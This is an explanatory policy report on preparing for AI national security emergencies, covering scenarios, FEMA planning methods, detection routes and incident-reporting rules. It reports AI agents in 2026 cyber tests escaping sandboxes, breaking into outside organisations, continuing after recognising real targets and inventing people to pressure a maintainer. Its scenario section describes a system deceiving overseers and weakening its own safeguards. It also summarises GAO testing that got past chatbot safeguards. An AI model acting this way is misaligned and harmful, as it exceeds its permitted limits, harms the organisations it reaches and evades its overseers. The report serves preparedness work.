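# Preparedness plans for AI national security emergencies, and how to test them with exercises

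## What is an AI national security emergency, and what does preparing for one involve?

An AI national security emergency, or AI emergency, is a time-sensitive threat to a country's security that arises from the development, theft, misuse or uncontrolled behaviour of an AI system. For example, a foreign state might steal a powerful model from an American company, or a system might break into other organisations' computers while its developer has lost track of it. Preparing for an AI emergency means deciding in advance who would notice it, which officials would have to be told, and what they could do in the hours or days available. Governments have long prepared for epidemics and terrorist attacks in this way. The proposal to do the same for AI took its present form in 2024.

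A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Training a model produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and nobody can delete that copy remotely. Some developers deliberately publish their weights. A model released this way is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with limited human supervision. It may write and run programs, open accounts or send messages for hours on end.

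Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The House of Lords Library described two routes to it in a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026. In the passive route, people stop supervising the system properly, because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can oversee. In the active route, the system undermines human control, either because somebody designed it to or because its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended. The debate followed a speech in which Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's security service, named AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" as a potential future risk. In a control incident, which is much smaller, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and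 that breach its operator's limits, but the operator may well switch it off an hour later.

### Where an ordinary incident ends

Most harm from AI is not an emergency in this sense. A biased hiring tool or a chatbot's bad medical advice can do real damage, but courts, regulators and the companies themselves can deal with it over months. Public databases of AI incidents rightly use broad criteria. The OECD's monitor listed the breach described below (*Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, 2026) because it directly harmed property, and a far smaller breach could qualify on the same ground. Ordinary cyber incidents are also common, and the victim's own staff usually handle them with some hired help.

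Speed, scale and the need for government action distinguish an emergency from other incidents. Speed here means the time left to act, which can be short even when the damage is slow. If a thief copies a model's weights, the theft may hurt nobody for months, but there may be only a few hours to stop the copy from spreading.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four reportable categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury up to more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The upper threshold cannot usefully define an emergency, because a government that waited for that much harm would respond too late.

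The main difference between an AI national security emergency and other AI incidents is that an emergency requires government action. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) reserves federal effort for "events no state can manage alone" or that no private company can coordinate independently, provided they threaten security, the economy, public health or infrastructure. This test is workable for AI too. A developer can shut down its own model, but it cannot order a rival or a cloud provider to do the same, or negotiate with a foreign government that has taken its weights.

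### The case for preparing without agreed odds

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., July 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to such threats, using three hypothetical scenarios: an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a model's weights, and an open-weight model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

Wasil and colleagues start from the fact that experts disagree. They list five assumptions: AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do AI research; the systems could acquire dangerous capabilities; they could become agents with goals of their own; capabilities could grow faster than the techniques for controlling them; and developers may be unable to determine what goals the agents have. Wasil and colleagues argue that a large share of leading researchers find these assumptions plausible, and that if even some are true,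 there are risks worth preparing for. They do not try to show that any of the assumptions is true or how likely each one is. They consider waiting for consensus a gamble, because scientists may agree only when an emergency is already close.

Wasil and colleagues therefore borrow from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing who will attack, when, or which pathogen will spread. The institution they most want to copy is the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, a White House office created in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, whose duties include ensuring that plans exist for specific biological threats. The analogy is good but imperfect, because planners for epidemics and terrorism can study a long record of real cases, while planners for AI had almost none in 2024. The first signs of trouble with a new model are also likely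 to appear inside a private company, where a health ministry's surveillance methods are not much help. To detect those signs, Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with developers' staff, like those that aviation and nuclear inspectors conduct, and auditors who work inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

"Plausible" is a low standard, though, and the present US administration has rejected one very like it. In its June 2026 strategy, the White House asked for risk estimates based on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An official who holds that view will not be persuaded by the 2024 paper's takeover story, which involves engineered pandemics and which Wasil and colleagues themselves call quite unlikely taken on its own. The objection is strong when applied to spending, because a government with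 a fixed budget has to rank its threats and needs at least rough odds to do so. It is much weaker against a list of telephone numbers or a page stating which agency leads, which cost almost nothing and are useful across many scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of. Plausibility is therefore enough to justify writing a plan, but expensive or coercive measures need more justification.

The paper's most practically useful idea is to divide preparedness into three stages. Detection means that officials receive information about a threat. Escalation means that they recognise it as a threat and pass it up to someone with the authority to act. Response means that those in authority intervene soon enough to have some effect.

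Each stage can fail by itself, so a government that spends everything on expert testing of models has covered only the first, detection. Even detection could fail under the reporting rules in force when Wasil and colleagues wrote, because a developer that noticed a worrying capability halfway through development, outside a formal safety test, had no duty to tell the government. If a junior official does hear of the capability, he may not know whom to call, or his superior may drop the matter because he doesn't see why a model that is good at AI research should worry anyone. If the warning does reach the top, the officials there may have no plan, or the model's weights may already be on someone else's servers, in which case most of the options are gone.

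### Does preparing slow innovation?

Some of the measures that Wasil and colleagues describe would affect innovation, although they conclude that governments can invest in preparedness "without affecting innovation" while the debate over regulation continues. A hotline with trained staff, briefings for officials, written plans, drills and a clear division of labour between agencies would require little from developers. Regular interviews and resident auditors would require some staff time and considerable openness. But the paper also suggests that the government could restrict the weights of models above some capability threshold to data centres cut off from outside networks, and could prohibit the open release of certain models. In its first scenario, the government halts development of the dangerous system within 48 hours and later probably nationalises the research.

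Events in 2026 give some idea of how much containment disrupts AI development. After its models broke into another company in July, OpenAI (2026) introduced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and it later delayed the release of its Astra model. Anthropic, a rival developer, stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of a similar problem. The companies chose these steps themselves after problems arose, so the steps don't show how disruptive government planning would be. They could even support planning ahead, because an incident also slows research, and a company that tightens its controls early may lose less time than one that has to stop everything later. Which approach would slow research more is an open question. The paper's claim is right about plans and drills but wrong about many of the powers a plan would use.

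### The American preparedness cycle

As a first step, Wasil and colleagues suggest adding AI to the national preparedness system that American emergency managers already use. Federal law (*6 USC 744*) requires the president, acting through the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to develop this system, and names training and exercises among its components. The system has five mission areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Guarding model weights would fall under protection, for instance, and shutting down a runaway agent under response. Across the five areas, FEMA lists 32 core capabilities that the country as a whole should have, such as planning, public warning and cybersecurity.

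The work runs in a cycle, which FEMA's *National Preparedness System* sets out in six parts:

1. Identifying and assessing risk.
2. Estimating capability requirements, meaning what it would take to deal with those risks.
3. Building and sustaining capabilities.
4. Planning to deliver capabilities, which includes coordinating plans with other organisations.
5. Validating capabilities, to see whether all this works as intended.
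6. Reviewing and updating.

The 2024 paper refers to six components but lists only five, omitting the fourth, planning, presumably by mistake.

Exercises belong to the fifth part. FEMA describes them as a way to find gaps in plans and capabilities, which assumes that a plan exists. Without one, an exercise cannot validate anything, though it can still teach the players something. The parts do not have to be done in order. FEMA's *Lesson 4*, from its training course, notes that they are "not necessarily linear steps" and may run at the same time. Officials may therefore reasonably hold an exercise early to learn what a plan would need, as long as they do not report the result as a passed test.

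The system is under political pressure. In March 2025 the White House ordered a review of several preparedness policies, including the 2011 presidential directive that underlies the cycle. Its June 2026 strategy went further, declaring that the all-hazards approach, which uses one general set of capabilities for any kind of disaster, "has reached the limit of its utility". The strategy also promised a National Risk Register to direct money to the risks that matter most. AI preparedness therefore depends heavily on whether the register includes AI. The strategy mentions artificial intelligence twice, both times as something for America to build and use rather than as a risk.

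### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, a month after that strategy appeared, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards for the purpose and confined them to a test environment with no direct internet access. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* dates the models' first escape attempts to around 9 July. From 11 to 13 July the models were inside the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Nobody had told them to go there. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that they were looking for the answers to the test.

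The harm was real but limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models. OpenAI's technical report in August gave more detail, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, agents were still extending their access within OpenAI's network.

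Those three stages from 2024 fit what went wrong fairly well. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. Some detection had therefore worked, but the people who received the warnings did not act on them. Axios reports that OpenAI concedes some of these early signals could have led to a quicker response. All of this happened within one company, before any government was involved.

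The date the government became involved is harder to establish. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose models were responsible. On 23 July, The National (2026) could not find out whether OpenAI had notified federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A news report on the website of Democratic congressman Ted Lieu quotes a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on the disclosure. On 29 July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still listed the federal timeline as unknown.

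Quite possibly no law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the breach. Covino and colleagues note that federal law imposes no duty to report incidents with internal models. The only state reporting category that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets every part of that test. KQED reports that California's law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to provoke the behaviour in question, which this one arguably was not.

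OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a mistake in the set-up, so Anthropic regards the episode as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair up to a point, but one of the models carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic found the cases on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

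The next day, a similar incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, found no resulting real-world harm, and informed GitHub, the platform involved, and other affected parties. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no model had escaped. It also cautions that the events were few, that some safety filters were off, and that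 it cannot say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

None of these was an AI emergency as defined above. They were control incidents that did little damage, and the operators could still switch their models off. They all arose in tests of hacking ability with safeguards reduced, so they are poor evidence about everyday use. But in January 2026 the House of Lords Library could describe the pathways to loss of control as theoretical, and by August agents from two leading developers had attacked real organisations without instructions to do so. An incident of this kind that is too large for the operator and the victim to handle between them is still hypothetical.

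The delays before detection are the most useful figures for a planner. AISI took about three days to get from the first unsanctioned action to the alert. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, nine or ten days after it began. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, a delay of about three months. Wasil and colleagues list what a government should do in the first 48 hours, but they count from detection, so those 48 hours don't include these delays.

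## Which emergencies should a plan cover?

No government can plan for every way AI might threaten a country, so planners pick a few scenarios that would force different decisions. The three that Wasil and colleagues developed in 2024 are still a good place to start, because each runs from the first warning to the point where the government has few options left. In all three, that point comes before most people would notice anything wrong.

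### Runaway AI research

Wasil and colleagues set their loss-of-control scenario inside a leading company whose AI system already helps its researchers work two to three times as fast. The next system raises that to about ten times. In tests, it can tell when it is being evaluated, nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it, and find new vulnerabilities in the software that confines it. The safety team asks for a slowdown. The leadership refuses, because a less careful rival might develop more advanced AI first, and lets the system run much of the research. The system also suggests security measures, which the staff adopt without always understanding why they should work. Within a few days to a few months, it far surpasses the best human scientists, and by then its earlier versions have designed most of the safeguards around it.

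It is easier to act before the company hands over the research, when a pause would only delay its work and possibly lose it its lead. Afterwards, a copy of the system running in a remote data centre would be very hard to find and switch off. Lost understanding is also hard to recover, because staff who no longer know how their own safeguards work cannot tell whether a repair has succeeded.

The later part of the story is much more speculative, because the system has to win over executives, gather resources and build weapons without anyone stopping it. A planner does not need that part, because the government faces the same decision about whether to halt the research even if the result is only a very capable system that nobody understands.

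### A stolen model

In the theft scenario, the company behaves well. It has built a similarly powerful model, considers its safeguards inadequate and plans to pause development for at least a few months to improve them. A foreign state learns of the model and steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. It uses the model to build stronger ones, then either loses control of them or turns them against other countries.

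A theft is easiest to deal with before the copying starts, when intelligence agencies may have picked up signs that somebody is planning it. The government could then order a security lockdown of the data centre, confront the suspected state through diplomats, or disrupt its hackers' operations. Once a copy has spread, there is no easy remedy. Wasil and colleagues think the government might have to reach an agreement with everyone who holds the weights, and it may not know who they are. The thief's lead over other developers will shrink as newer models appear, but the stolen model will keep any dangerous abilities it had.

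Pausing runaway research in the previous scenario leaves a powerful model on a company's servers for months, which gives a thief more time to steal it. A government that halts the research should therefore secure the model's weights on the same day. Wasil and colleagues put both steps in the first 48 hours of their response plan.

### A published model and biological weapons

In the biological scenario, a company finds in testing that its new model could help people make biological weapons, so it adds safeguards that make the model refuse such requests. Some of its scientists doubt that the safeguards will hold once outsiders can modify the model, but the executives publish the weights, so nobody has to steal them. Within a few months somebody finds a cheap way to get around the safeguards, and from then on anyone with a copy can use the model without them.

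The last easy time to intervene is before a company publishes the model, when a delay would mean only that one company loses some money and prestige. After publication, the government can still check who buys dangerous materials, but in this scenario the model also helps people evade those checks. If the company is foreign, the American government doesn't control the decision to publish.

The case for publication is serious. In the scenario, the company's less worried scientists argue that an open model would help biological defence more than attack, and the executives side with them. A speaker at a hearing called for capable American open-weight models as an alternative to foreign ones that the country cannot fully vet, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Neither argument is a reason to skip testing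 before release, but current US policy skips it for open-weight models. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, citing Reuters, reports that officials told developers during the summer of 2026 that the government's voluntary pre-release tests would leave these models out.

### The 2024 assumptions since then

Two of the five assumptions behind these scenarios have clearly come true. AI systems have acquired dangerous capabilities, at least in hacking, and they have become agents that pursue a goal through many steps. OpenAI's models showed both in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face.

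That breach is weaker evidence that developers cannot determine what goals their agents have. The models seem to have been looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI itself had set, so the developer supplied the goal, though not the methods. The summer's incidents make it more plausible that capabilities will outgrow the techniques for controlling them, but all of those incidents happened in tests with safeguards reduced. The loss-of-control scenario depends most on the assumption that AI is sharply speeding up AI research, which is also the hardest assumption to judge from outside because the best evidence is inside the companies.

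### Attacks on power, finance and communications

Attackers have already used AI agents in real operations. Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to a federal office about largely autonomous cyberattacks that had succeeded against several targets, and asked for answers by 9 January 2026. In one case described in the letter, which Hassan's office published, the attacker got Anthropic's Claude to map a victim's network and pick out its most valuable systems.

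An AI-run attack on a power company or a bank would at first look like any other cyberattack, but AI agents can work on many targets at once and change their methods without waiting for a person. FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* warned that AI lets adversaries "strike harder and with less warning". In one of its examples, false data fed into an important sensor could make a system shut itself off. The report also describes how failures spread between connected systems. A long power cut, for instance, would eventually knock out the phone service that repair crews and hospitals need.

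Most of this damage is reversible. Engineers can restore electricity and a bank can rebuild its records from backups, though nobody can undo deaths in a winter blackout. The damage is easiest to limit before the attack, when owners can fix weaknesses and practise running equipment by hand. Attribution is slow, as it was for Hugging Face, because the victim sees only an intruder and the AI provider, if there is one, sees only a customer's account.

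### Attack planning with chatbots

A chatbot can also help somebody plan a conventional attack. At Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested how easily the four most-used platforms would help. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible information for an attack.

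The investigators worked covertly in April 2026. They randomly assigned each platform either a bombing meant to kill many people or an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Each platform supplied targets, timing and methods in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

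The plans contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one had roads in the wrong places and that in another, high walls would have made the targets hard to see. GAO also acknowledges that none of the information was new. But the platforms turned it into a viable plan within hours, instead of weeks or months.

One run per platform is too few to show how often such an attempt would succeed. Readers also cannot use the results to compare the companies, because GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan. Google replied that the tests had used earlier models. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but it did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. A written plan also does not mean that someone could carry out the attack.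 However, ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings, and users in Yemen who tried to build missiles with a model's help and failed.

The most useful finding for emergency planning may be that the safeguards reacted every time. A provider that suspends an account has a warning that the police probably lack, and somebody has to decide whether to pass it on. The police would handle a single plot much like any other. An AI emergency would arise if many people acted on such help at about the same time, or if a successful attack on the grid did more damage than the local authorities could manage.

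### Crises between states

An international crisis may involve an AI system that works as intended, or one that has not been built yet. Wasil and colleagues briefly describe a scenario in which the United States is on track to build AI that could undermine nuclear deterrence, meaning that a rival could no longer count on its nuclear weapons to protect it. The rival might act before the system was ready. States could also come into conflict over the computing power needed for AI, especially over Taiwan, because it is important in making chips.

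Such a crisis would probably build up for months or years. Acting is easiest before either government has committed itself in public, and a first military strike would be irreversible. Wasil and colleagues recommend unofficial talks between experts, agreed limits on dangerous capabilities, and a fast way for governments to tell each other about an AI emergency.

Several measures that help in the other scenarios could make this one worse. The government might respond to runaway research by moving development into a secret national laboratory and cutting China off from advanced chips. It might threaten retaliation after an attempted theft. A rival could read any of these steps as a bid for dominance, so a plan that includes them needs to specify who will explain them to the rival and how soon.

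Wasil and colleagues add a scenario in which the leaders of an AI company use a powerful system to seize power. Nearly all plans for the other emergencies rely on the developer's cooperation, and this scenario shows why that is a weakness.

### One label for very different events

People use "loss of control" for anything from a disobedient coding tool to human extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works to find out what writers mean by the term. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage.

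One proposal divides loss of control into three degrees. A Deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain. One example is a coding system that wiped a company's database after someone told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports until people take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Of the proposal's 12 concrete scenarios, eight are Bounded and four are Strict.

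Stix and colleagues set the line between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion of damage. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, so a single response plan for "loss of control" would have to cover events that differ in size by a factor of roughly 18,000.

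The categories are more useful than the measurements behind them. Stix and colleagues rate each scenario for severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), using the same economic estimate for both. Their graph therefore cannot show an event that does little damage but is hard to stop. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents did limited harm but were still active three days after the breach became public. The event's economic cost presumably made it a Deviation, but it was harder to contain than the definition allows.

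Stix and colleagues exclude Deviations from loss of control, as does the definition used here. They add that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and that it may be hard to say when control was lost. Planners therefore have good reason to watch small incidents closely, but not to activate a national plan for each one.

### How planners choose, and what they do next

The most likely emergencies often differ from those that would strain a government most. FEMA reports that American communities consistently named cyberattacks as the most likely threat from 2019 to 2023, but in 2023 they thought earthquakes and hurricanes would put the most stress on their capabilities. A set of AI scenarios needs both kinds. It should include attack planning with chatbots because people already do this, and loss of control of an AI system because that could overwhelm every other arrangement.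 The scenarios should also lead to different decisions. A planner would learn little from two scenarios about stolen model weights that differ only in the thief's nationality.

These answers come from the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, or THIRA, which communities must complete to take part in certain federal grant programmes. FEMA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)* lists three steps: identify the threats, give them context, and set capability targets. The companion review then measures the capability gap, which is the difference between those targets and what the community can do now. WaterISAC's *Overview and Methodology for Completing 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification* (2019) explains that FEMA published a method for a national version in 2019, after a 2018 law required it to assess such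 gaps.

An AI-run attack on electricity shows how the method works. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. Threat: foreign attackers direct AI agents at the control systems of three power companies in one state, on the same January night.
2. Impact: 600,000 homes lose electricity for four days. Hospitals switch to generators, and mobile phone masts fail when their batteries run out.
3. Capability target: within six hours of the first report, a specialist team is at work in each of the three companies, cutting the agents off from the control systems.
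4. Gap: the state has one such team, and it needs 12 hours to reach a site. The state is therefore two teams short, and the team it has is six hours too slow.

The method works well here because officials can count teams and hours and ask for money to add more. It works less well for the agents, which may be running on an AI provider's computers elsewhere. A sensible target would be for the provider to suspend the attackers' account within an hour of a request. The state cannot buy that with a grant, because it depends on the provider's cooperation or on legal powers the state may not have.

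The early steps are difficult for AI as well. In the national version, assessors identify which "realistic" threats would be the hardest to manage, so anyone who thinks runaway research is unrealistic will drop it before its impact has been estimated. Federal agencies also lacked good instructions for judging AI risks to systems such as water and electricity. In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), GAO asked the Department of Homeland Security to fix this. RAND, a research organisation, points out that novel threats have upset old assumptions, but also that communities need to assess their risks with as little burden as possible. A separate assessment for each kind of AI emergency would probably be too much work for most of them.

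### One plan with annexes, or separate plans?

Emergency managers usually write one all-hazards plan and attach annexes for particular hazards. The City of Riviera Beach, Florida (2019) reviewed its own plan and called for a basic section, annexes for functions such as emergency support, and hazard annexes that match the county's Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment. Another annex could cover AI emergencies. This would fit the recommendation in FEMA's 2024 report to align all preparedness work with all-hazards plans.

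The best argument for an annex is that responders may not know for hours or days that AI is involved. During a blackout, people need the same generators, shelters and public warnings whatever caused it. If officials had to identify the cause before choosing a plan, they would lose the time when they could help most. Staff also use the basic plan in storms and floods, so they know it far better than they would know a special plan for AI.

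Wasil and colleagues want formal plans for specific AI scenarios, with flowcharts and the contact details of officials, AI companies and computing providers. One reason for separate plans is timing. In the runaway research, theft and open-weight scenarios, action is easiest before there is any visible damage, so a plan triggered by damage would start too late. Another reason is that different people have to act. A company's security staff and the intelligence agencies would have to secure a model's weights, and they may be using secret information that a city's emergency manager is not cleared to see.

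The timing argument is convincing for those three scenarios and for crises between states, which all need their own plans. It is much weaker for attacks on infrastructure and for plots made with the help of chatbots. An annex is enough for these if it includes instructions for reaching the AI providers. An escaped system that caused a blackout would activate both kinds of plan, so officials would have to decide beforehand who is in charge when the plans overlap.

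The table compares the six scenarios. Its entries are judgements based on the cases above, and a real emergency could well differ. The last column shows who has to act first.

| Emergency | Warning time | Reversibility | Ease of attribution | Lead actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control after AI speeds up AI research | Days to months, if the developer shares what it sees | Good before the handover of research, poor once copies run elsewhere | Easy while the system stays with its developer, hard for a hidden copy | The developer, then the president |
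| Theft of a powerful model's weights | Perhaps weeks if intelligence agencies notice the planning, hours once copying starts | Almost none after a copy has spread | Hard and often slow | The developer's security staff and intelligence agencies |
| Biological weapons made easier by an open-weight model | Perhaps months between publication and misuse | None for the publication, partial for an outbreak | Hard, because anyone may have a copy | The developer before publication, health agencies after an attack |
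| AI-run attack on power, finance or communications | Little or none | Good for services, none for deaths | Hard at first, easier if an AI provider has records | The owner of the system under attack |
| Attack planning with a chatbot | Hours to weeks, if the provider reports the account | Good until the attack | Fairly easy if the provider has records | The AI provider and the police |
| Crisis between states over AI | Months or years of tension, then perhaps hours | Good until the first strike | Easy to name the governments, hard to judge their intentions | The president |

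## How would officials find out, and when should they declare an emergency?

In most of the emergencies described above, someone at an AI company would be the first to notice something wrong. Their warning would then have to go through several people, any of whom could delay it: the company's managers and lawyers, the official who receives their message, a specialist who can judge it, and a senior security official who can brief the president or prime minister.

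Sometimes a warning never leaves the team that first sees it. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm on 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. A company may also wait to tell officials until it has all the facts. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but took a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

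The warning can stall again inside the government if an official does not know whom to call. Even the head of government may have no agreed standard for deciding whether the situation is an emergency.

The longest delay can come before anyone detects the incident. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A reporting deadline would have made little difference, because such deadlines usually run from the date the company discovers the incident.

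### What each source of warning can see

Companies know the most about their own models, since they have the logs, the weights and staff who can recognise normal behaviour. But they can report only what they notice, and they choose when to report it. After the Hugging Face breach, AI firms disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months late. Independent researchers had found some of them first, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

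Officials would also learn little from incident reports about slow changes such as runaway research, because there may be no incident to report until it is too late. A framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation could help by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the framework as a way for the federal government to look more closely at this work.

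Interviews with staff could pick up the same trend earlier. Wasil and colleagues suggest monthly conversations with researchers at the three to five leading developers about their models' most worrying capabilities, how much AI is speeding up their research, and whether their company takes safety seriously. Researchers may voice doubts that would never get into a formal report. However, monthly interviews are far too slow to catch a theft that takes hours, and they depend on staff being frank with a government official about their employer.

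Whistleblowers can reveal what managers want to hide, but they are rare and often know only some of the facts. In an open letter quoted by Wasil and colleagues, former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind point out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. An employee who reports a legal experiment as dangerous may therefore have no protection. A hotline would be relatively cheap, because the government could add trained staff to an existing one, such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, but it would also attract many mistaken reports.

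Government evaluators can test a model's dangerous abilities directly and compare models from different companies, but they learn much less about what a model is doing on its developer's servers at any given moment. In the United States, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, run voluntary tests before release. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the center, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This could get an urgent warning to senior officials faster, but it also lets political staff see a finding, and perhaps soften it, before anyone else sees it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the federal process were still confidential in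 August, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a finding had been softened.

Intelligence agencies are the only source likely to warn that a model's weights will be stolen before the copying starts. They may intercept messages showing that a foreign state knows about the model and wants them, or notice someone quietly buying large amounts of AI hardware. They are badly placed to see a model misbehaving inside an American company.

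### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors who work inside a company can see much of what its staff see without reporting to its managers. Two developers adopted versions of this in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

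METR had already tried a shorter version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out as they work. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment ended on 16 March, but the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins happened in April and OpenAI's happened in July. A visit of a few weeks would therefore have missed them all, which is a good argument for having assessors stay.

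Even permanent assessors mainly produce reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own analysis of the risks from automated research, then published an updated review to reflect the changes it expected the company to make. This scrutiny is useful but too slow for an emergency. To provide warning, assessors would need to work at every leading developer and have permission to phone a named government official the same day, without waiting for a redaction review. On 3 December the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), but the accord behind it is not binding.

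### What companies have to report, and by when

Federal law does not clearly require American companies to report breakouts, so their reporting duties come mainly from state and European rules. The table lists these rules as Fischer and Presta described them at the end of November 2026, when New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect.

| Place | In force | What a company must report | Deadline |
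|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Yes | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York and Illinois | From the start of 2027 | Essentially the same critical safety incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| European Union | Yes | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |

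Fifteen days is far too long for an emergency in which the government's most useful steps fall within the first 48 hours. New York's 72 hours is better but still too long.

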